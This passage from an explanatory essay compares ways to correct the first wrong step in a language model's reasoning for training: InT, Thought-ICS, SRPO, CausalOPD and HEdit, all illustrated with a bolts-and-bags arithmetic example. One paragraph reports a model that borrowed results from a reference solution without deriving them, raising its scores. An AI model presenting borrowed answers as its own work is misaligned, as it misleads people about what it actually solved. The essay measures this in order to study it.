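The cancellation in DPO applies to individual tokens, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Edit B makes the 360 in "10% of 360" more likely when the text above gives 340. To write that number, the model has to multiply the 15 and the 24 in the question. The edit could therefore improve the multiplication that went wrong in step 1, even though step 1 gets no gradient. The argument is weaker for edit A, where the model would have to work out the whole problem without using the steps it has written.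 The model could instead learn to end this sort of text with £90.

Some evidence suggests that training carries over in this way. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO update on a single pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, but hardly affected unrelated responses. With many pairs, updates for one could interfere with another, which may be one reason preferred responses sometimes become less likely. Edits A and B leave the false 340 in the text, so this spillover could reinforce the mistake as easily as the correction.

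RISE provides evidence of transfer between less similar tasks. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2-7B improved from 43.9% to 47.5% on a set of programming tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B improved from 60.3% to 67.6%. However, Llama's score on one measure of logical reasoning fell from 13.5% to 12.0%. Xu and colleagues planted errors at their origin, so these results show that what a model learns from such edits can transfer to other kinds of task, but not that this is true of downstream edits.

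A second argument for edits like B is that models will always make some mistakes, so it is useful for them to learn how to continue correctly after one. Suppose a model gets step 1 right 60% of the time and recovers from 10% of its errors, so that 64% of its final answers are right. Raising recovery to 80% brings this to 92%, while raising success at step 1 to 90% brings it to 91%. The two improvements are about equally useful to someone who needs only the final answer, but 40% of solutions still contain a false first step after the first improvement, compared with 10% after the second.

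Edit B also teaches the model a poor way to recover from an error, since the text changes from 340 to 360 without comment. An editor who left the 340 but added "15 × 24 is in fact 360" would teach the model to correct itself openly.

The best available evidence on recovery is indirect. In *on-policy distillation*, a stronger model supplies next-token probabilities throughout the weaker model's own attempts, including after a mistake. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that this wastes effort, because much of the later feedback only patches the earlier error, and the wrong openings become rarer as the model improves. Their own method better balanced learning hard problems with keeping existing abilities in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The exception was OLMo-2-7B on grade-school problems, where distillation solved 49.6% of the hard ones and their method solved 23.6%, both with a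 32-billion-parameter teacher, so training on what follows a mistake can work well in some cases.

But distillation also gives feedback at the origin, so even that result doesn't isolate the value of learning to recover. A direct test would train copies of one model on edits A to D of the same failed solutions, then count how often each copy gets the first step right on new problems and how often it reaches the right answer. No published experiment seems to have done this.

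## Correcting the first wrong step and regenerating the rest

An editor can correct the first wrong step, delete everything after it, and let the model write the rest again. In 2026, several research groups built training methods on this idea.

### Intervention Training

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, had a model correct its own failed attempts at hard mathematics problems. Their method, Intervention Training (InT), works as follows:

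1. The model attempts a problem and gets the wrong answer.
2. The same model receives the problem, its attempt and a reference solution, and checks the attempt step by step.
3. It names the first critical error. This is a factual or logical mistake that invalidates the current line of reasoning and that the attempt doesn't correct later.
4. It writes one replacement step, which should sketch the way forward without giving the answer.
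5. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer. The model continues 32 times from each of the others, and they keep those from which at least one continuation succeeds.
6. They fine-tune the model on the correct steps before the error plus the replacement. The training text stops there.
7. They train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers.

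Suppose the model swaps two digits in the bolts solution and writes 360 − 36 = 342. The training text would then be:

1. 15 × 24 = 360 bolts
2. 10% of 360 = 36 faulty bolts
3. 360 − 36 = 324 good bolts

The old steps 4 and 5, which turned 342 bolts into 19 bags and £95, are gone. For the original solution, with 340 in step 1, cutting the text after the corrected step would leave a single line of training text, "15 × 24 = 360". Edit C makes the same correction but keeps "10% of 340" below it, so fine-tuning on it would reinforce the old 340 along with the corrected 360.

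A team could also include the new, correct ending in the training text. Yang and colleagues tried this and compared several other choices on 235 problems.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Problems solved at least once | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps and replacement | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, without requiring a successful continuation | 196 | 5.06% |
| Replacement, without training on the steps before it | 162 | 2.87% |
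| Correct steps, replacement and new ending | 111 | 2.31% |

The new endings were correct, so stale numbers can't explain the last row. The researchers suggest that copying one ending leaves the model with fewer alternatives to explore during reinforcement learning, but these scores appear to come from the model before that stage, so they don't test the explanation. Length may also matter, because a replacement usually has fewer than 200 tokens while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000. A long ending could easily outweigh the correction.

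### Removing the wrong step was not enough

Before any training, the researchers tested the replacements on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They had the model continue from different points.

| The model continues from | Attempts that succeeded | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.0984% | 40 |
| The correct steps and the wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
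| The correct steps only | 0.0726% | 31 |
| The correct steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| The correct steps and a replacement written with it | 1.56% | 80 |

Deleting the wrong step made almost no difference. When the model could choose that step again, it nearly always still failed. Starting over from the question worked slightly better than keeping the "correct" steps, so some of those steps may contain an unnoticed error or commit the model to a poor plan. Only the replacement step written using the reference solution helped much.

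The paper describes this as a 22-fold increase, but its success rates are inconsistent with its counts of solved problems. It reports 32 continuations per problem, or 10,688 in all. A success rate of 0.0713% would mean fewer than eight successes, too few for 29 solved problems. Even one success on each of the 29 would make the rate 0.27% and the increase less than sixfold. The counts of solved problems still clearly favour the replacement, by 80 to 29.

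The result also depends on how hard the problems are. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 100 problems that Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly but had not failed 128 times in a row. When the model continued from just before its first error, with no help, it reached the right answer 30.25% of the time. For a slip like 15 × 24 = 340, deleting the step may well be enough, because the model has a fair chance of getting it right next time.

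On the hard problems, the replacement probably does more than correct one step. The prompt includes an instruction to revise a replacement if it lacks "any key insights necessary to solve the problem". In the bolts problem, the replacement might be "15 × 24 = 360, and I still have to take off the faulty tenth before filling the bags", which corrects the product and also supplies a plan. The increase from 0.0726% to 1.56% therefore doesn't prove that the attempt first went wrong at the named step. A fairer test would insert the same information elsewhere in the attempt.

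The nearest comparison uses hints, which are opening passages of the reference solution. On 176 problems that the model had failed even with hints, it solved 11 when continuing from the correct steps and a hint, 18 from the correct steps and a replacement, and 25 from all three. But hints and replacements differ in the information they contain as well as in position. The quality of the replacement also matters. When a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the replacements for the 334 problems, the smaller model solved 101 of them instead of 80.

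### How much the training adds

The researchers started with about 4,000 hard problems and obtained a usable replacement for 1,076 of them. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first error in a sample of failed attempts. More than 60% of these errors came after step 50 according to one part of the paper, and over 70% according to another. This is compatible with the finding by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues that most first errors fall in the first 30% of the text, since these attempts can run to hundreds of steps. But because the first error often comes after so many steps, a hint about how to begin may do little to prevent it.

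The table shows results after reinforcement learning. The researchers tested on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, whose problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last column is calculated from the paper's scores on four competition test sets. On two of those sets, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets |
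|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.9% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's rewrites of whole attempts, then reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.9% |

Most of InT's 14-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench comes from reinforcement learning, which adds nearly 12 points by itself. The remaining 2.2 points amount to less than one problem out of 40. Across the four test sets, InT adds three points, which is better evidence that it helps, but the effect is still modest.

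After fine-tuning on its own complete rewrites, the model scored 10 points lower on IMO-AnswerBench than it did with InT. Fine-tuning on reference solutions cancelled the benefit of reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training text resemble edit E because they may share little with the failed attempt. Yang and colleagues found that, of the texts they compared, the model assigned the highest likelihood to InT's and the lowest to the reference solutions. This agrees with Deshmukh and colleagues' finding that a model learns less from corrections that are far from what it would write.

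### Finding the first error without a reference solution

InT needs a reference solution both to find the error and to write the replacement. If the model could find its own first error, a team could do without the reference solution, at least on problems where a second try has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Thought-ICS, a method that involves no training. The model writes one "thought" at a time (a single observation, calculation or deduction) and ends each with a marker. If the final answer is wrong, the model rereads the numbered thoughts and names the first incorrect one. The software deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the answer passes or the attempts run out.

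The researchers call the kept text clean if it ends before the first error. It was clean in 60 to 80% of cases when models wrote in separate thoughts, but in only 30 to 45% when they reasoned in ordinary continuous text. In continuous text, the models tended to pick a passage too late and miss the root cause. People who edit what first looks wrong may make the same mistake.

To locate the first error, the researchers used three other models as judges and took the earliest step any of them picked. All three picked the same step in only 51% of cases, though they were within one step of each other in 74%. They agreed less on continuous text, so part of the gap between the two formats may come from the judges.

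If the model locates the first mistake too late, the mistake stays in the text and the rewrite is less likely to succeed. Continuing from error-free text reached the right answer two to four times as often as continuing from text that still contained the error. Some of this difference could arise because easy problems are both easier to diagnose and easier to solve on a second try. In one of the paper's examples, the model identifies step 10 as the first mistake, rewrites from there and fails again. On the next round it identifies step 6, where the first mistake was, and succeeds.

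Thought-ICS improved on ordinary reasoning by 20 to 40% using an answer key to decide when to stop. Part of this gain came from writing the reasoning as separate thoughts, before any correction. The answer key also prevents changes to correct answers, so repeated attempts can only help. The researchers leave open whether the models are correcting themselves or just benefiting from well-organized retries.

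When the model had to judge its own answers without the answer key, it changed 10.9% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of its incorrect answers. A model that is right half the time would lose about 5.5 percentage points and gain 3.1. The researchers mostly fixed this by returning to the original answer whenever the model reported an error it couldn't locate or ran out of attempts.

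### Training from the reset point

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, uses the same kind of cut for training. A *reset* returns to an earlier point in an attempt and continues from there. In self-reset policy optimization (SRPO), the model identifies the first wrong thought in a failed attempt and generates four new continuations from just before it. It also generates four new attempts from the question.

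Each continuation gets a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. Its training weight is

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of four. Suppose the model returns to the point before "360 − 36 = 342", and two of the four continuations write 324 and reach £90 while the other two repeat the slip. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the good continuations get a weight of 1 and the bad ones −1. Training makes the former more likely and the latter less likely. It leaves the kept steps out of the loss.

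If all four continuations fail, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. That would nearly always happen on the 334 problems from the InT test, where a second try almost never succeeds. SRPO therefore suits problems that the model sometimes solves, while InT's replacements can make progress on problems it doesn't solve.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to choose the reset point carefully. Let p be the share of points in the model's attempts at which a clearly better next step exists. With random resets, their guarantee requires a number of samples proportional to 1/p². A perfect method for finding those points would remove that factor, so if one point in ten qualifies, the guarantee would require a hundredth as many samples. This result applies to a single update of an idealized algorithm, and no model locates its errors perfectly.

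Resets at the step the model identified did better than resets at random steps, which performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six of ten with OLMo-3-7B. Although the training problems all came from mathematics olympiads, SRPO doesn't seem to have taught Qwen to solve more olympiad problems. Qwen scored 25.5% on other problems from the same collection after SRPO and 26.0% with no training, while its score on commonsense questions rose from 65.8% to 80.6%.

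On coding problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as random resets or ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to check where the model had placed its resets on these problems, in attempts that averaged about 17 thoughts. Roughly half of the resets came at or before the first error, and the rest came too late.

| Kept text | At least one of four continuations succeeded |
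|---|---|
| Clean | 28.7% |
| Still contains the error | 16.3% |

With half the resets in each row, the overall rate is about 22.5%. Locating every error correctly would raise it by roughly six points, if the position of the reset explains the whole difference between the rows.

A late guess can also affect what the model learns. If the model identifies step 2 of the original bolts solution as the first error, "15 × 24 = 340" stays in place. InT might then write the replacement "10% of 360 = 36", and a continuation would reach £90 and pass the filter. Fine-tuning would raise the probability of the 340, as it does with edit B. SRPO leaves the kept steps out of the loss, so it wouldn't reinforce the 340 directly, but it would still reward continuations that switch to 360 without comment.

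### Several errors, and problems outside mathematics

Correcting the first error often isn't enough, because the new continuation may contain another. Shen and colleagues therefore repeat the repair. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the attempt and the reference solution, finds the earliest substantive error and rewrites that part. The smaller model being trained then continues from there. If it fails again, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searches only the new text for the next error.

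On 100 wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B, one round of repair led to the right answer in 51% of cases, two rounds in 85%, and three in 95%. Some of these recoveries are probably luck, since the experiment had no comparison where the model just tried again. DeepSeek also sees the reference solution and writes a new piece of the solution in every round, so the smaller model may have little left to do by the third.

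The researchers give DeepSeek's diagnosis to a frozen copy of the small model and compute the copy's next-token probabilities throughout the original wrong passage. They train the small model to match those probabilities, rather than fine-tuning it on the repaired text. After training with up to two rounds of repair, Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.2% on 90 competition problems, compared with 40.3% for an earlier method that gave the frozen copy the whole reference solution. Without the test of whether a repair leads to the right answer, the score was 40.6%, so most of the advantage seems to depend on that test.

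Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CausalOPD*, apply the idea to medical diagnosis, legal judgments and industrial faults. Their teacher model checks each step against written rules for the field, such as how a fault can spread through a machine, and marks it as verified, violated or unresolved. The method corrects the first violated step only if every step before it is verified. This leaves out many uncertain cases but makes an earlier error in the kept text less likely.

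Compared with a method that supervised whole answers, CausalOPD increased the share of correct reasoning paths by 23.4 percentage points on average. Right conclusions with wrong reasoning, like the result of edit A, fell from 15.7% to 4.4%. CausalOPD needs a good set of rules, and the model has to write each step in a fixed form that lists its evidence, rule and conclusion.

The four training methods agree on where to make the correction but not on which text to learn from.

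| Method | What finds the error | What training acts on |
|---|---|---|
| InT | the model itself, with a reference solution | the correct steps and the replacement |
| SRPO | the model itself | the new continuations |
| Shen and colleagues' method | a stronger model, with a reference solution | the wrong passage and, with less weight, the steps before it |
| CausalOPD | a teacher model, with rules and the known conclusion | the replacement and the new ending |

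InT did worse when it trained on the ending, but CausalOPD trains on it and reports large gains. No experiment compares these choices on the same problems.

### Correcting a step in the model's memory

HEdit, described in *Correcting in Hindsight* (2026), corrects an earlier step while the model is still working on the answer. A model stores numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read or written, and uses them to process later tokens. When HEdit detects internal signs of a contradiction, it searches for the earlier decision that caused it, slightly changes the keys and values stored there, and has the model resume from that point. HEdit adds less than 0.5% to the model's size and improved accuracy on difficult mathematics benchmarks by 2% to more than 10%.

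Changing the stored values for one step could have the same weakness as edit C. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule that customers may cancel an order only while it is pending. After a model had read everything, Li changed the stored keys and values for the status from "pending" to "shipped". The model still allowed the cancellation because it had already computed its conclusion while reading and stored it with later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. The status itself accounted for less than 1% of the decision. Recomputing everything after the status gave the right result.

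In the bolts solution, changing the stored 340 to 360 would likewise leave the 34 and the 306 in memory. This does no harm if HEdit discards everything after the corrected step, as the other methods do. If it keeps the later values, the model has to look at the corrected step again. Li found that this can happen. When an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step before deciding, changing the status alone was enough, though this varied a lot between models.

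Adding a short correction at the end of the text also worked, even without step-by-step reasoning. In the bolts solution, the correction would be "15 × 24 is in fact 360". The model was more likely to make the right decision when the correction simply gave the new value than when it told the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate.

### Borrowed results and answers nobody can check

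InT discards replacements that contain the final answer, but an intermediate result can reveal nearly as much. "The 15 crates fill 18 bags" doesn't mention the final answer, £90, but any competent model can calculate it from that sentence. The replacement would pass InT's filter, and fine-tuning on it would teach the model to write "18 bags" without working it out.

Shen and colleagues show how common such borrowing can be when a model sees a whole reference solution. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 99.2% when it was given the solution. After the researchers excluded answers that took a necessary result from the solution without deriving or checking it, the score was 75.8%. In a response to a 2025 AIME problem, the model outputs a question about where the number 56 comes from, then accepts the number because the reference solution uses it.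 InT's replacements are much shorter than whole solutions, and nobody seems to have counted how many contain results borrowed in this way. One possible check would be to give another model the kept steps and the replacement, without the reference solution, and ask whether the replacement follows.

Most of these methods also need a final answer that a program can check. Suppose a model writes a memo recommending a supplier and misreads a price in the second paragraph. An editor can correct the price and have the model rewrite the rest, but the new version may drop paragraphs the editor liked or introduce another mistake. There is no single correct answer to compare it with, so the editor has to read the whole memo again. Samanta and colleagues leave tasks without checkable answers to future work and note that resets may not suit tasks that lack clear steps.

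There is also little evidence from human correctors. *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training* (2025), an earlier version of InT, has an "oracle", such as a person, comment on a single wrong step, which takes much less work than writing a full solution. With these corrections and reinforcement learning, the model solved 16% more of the hard test problems that it had never solved before. In the four training methods compared above, however, models located the errors. People would sometimes misidentify the error too, as students did even on short school problems. If an attempt's first error comes after step 50, an annotator may also spend far longer finding it than correcting it.
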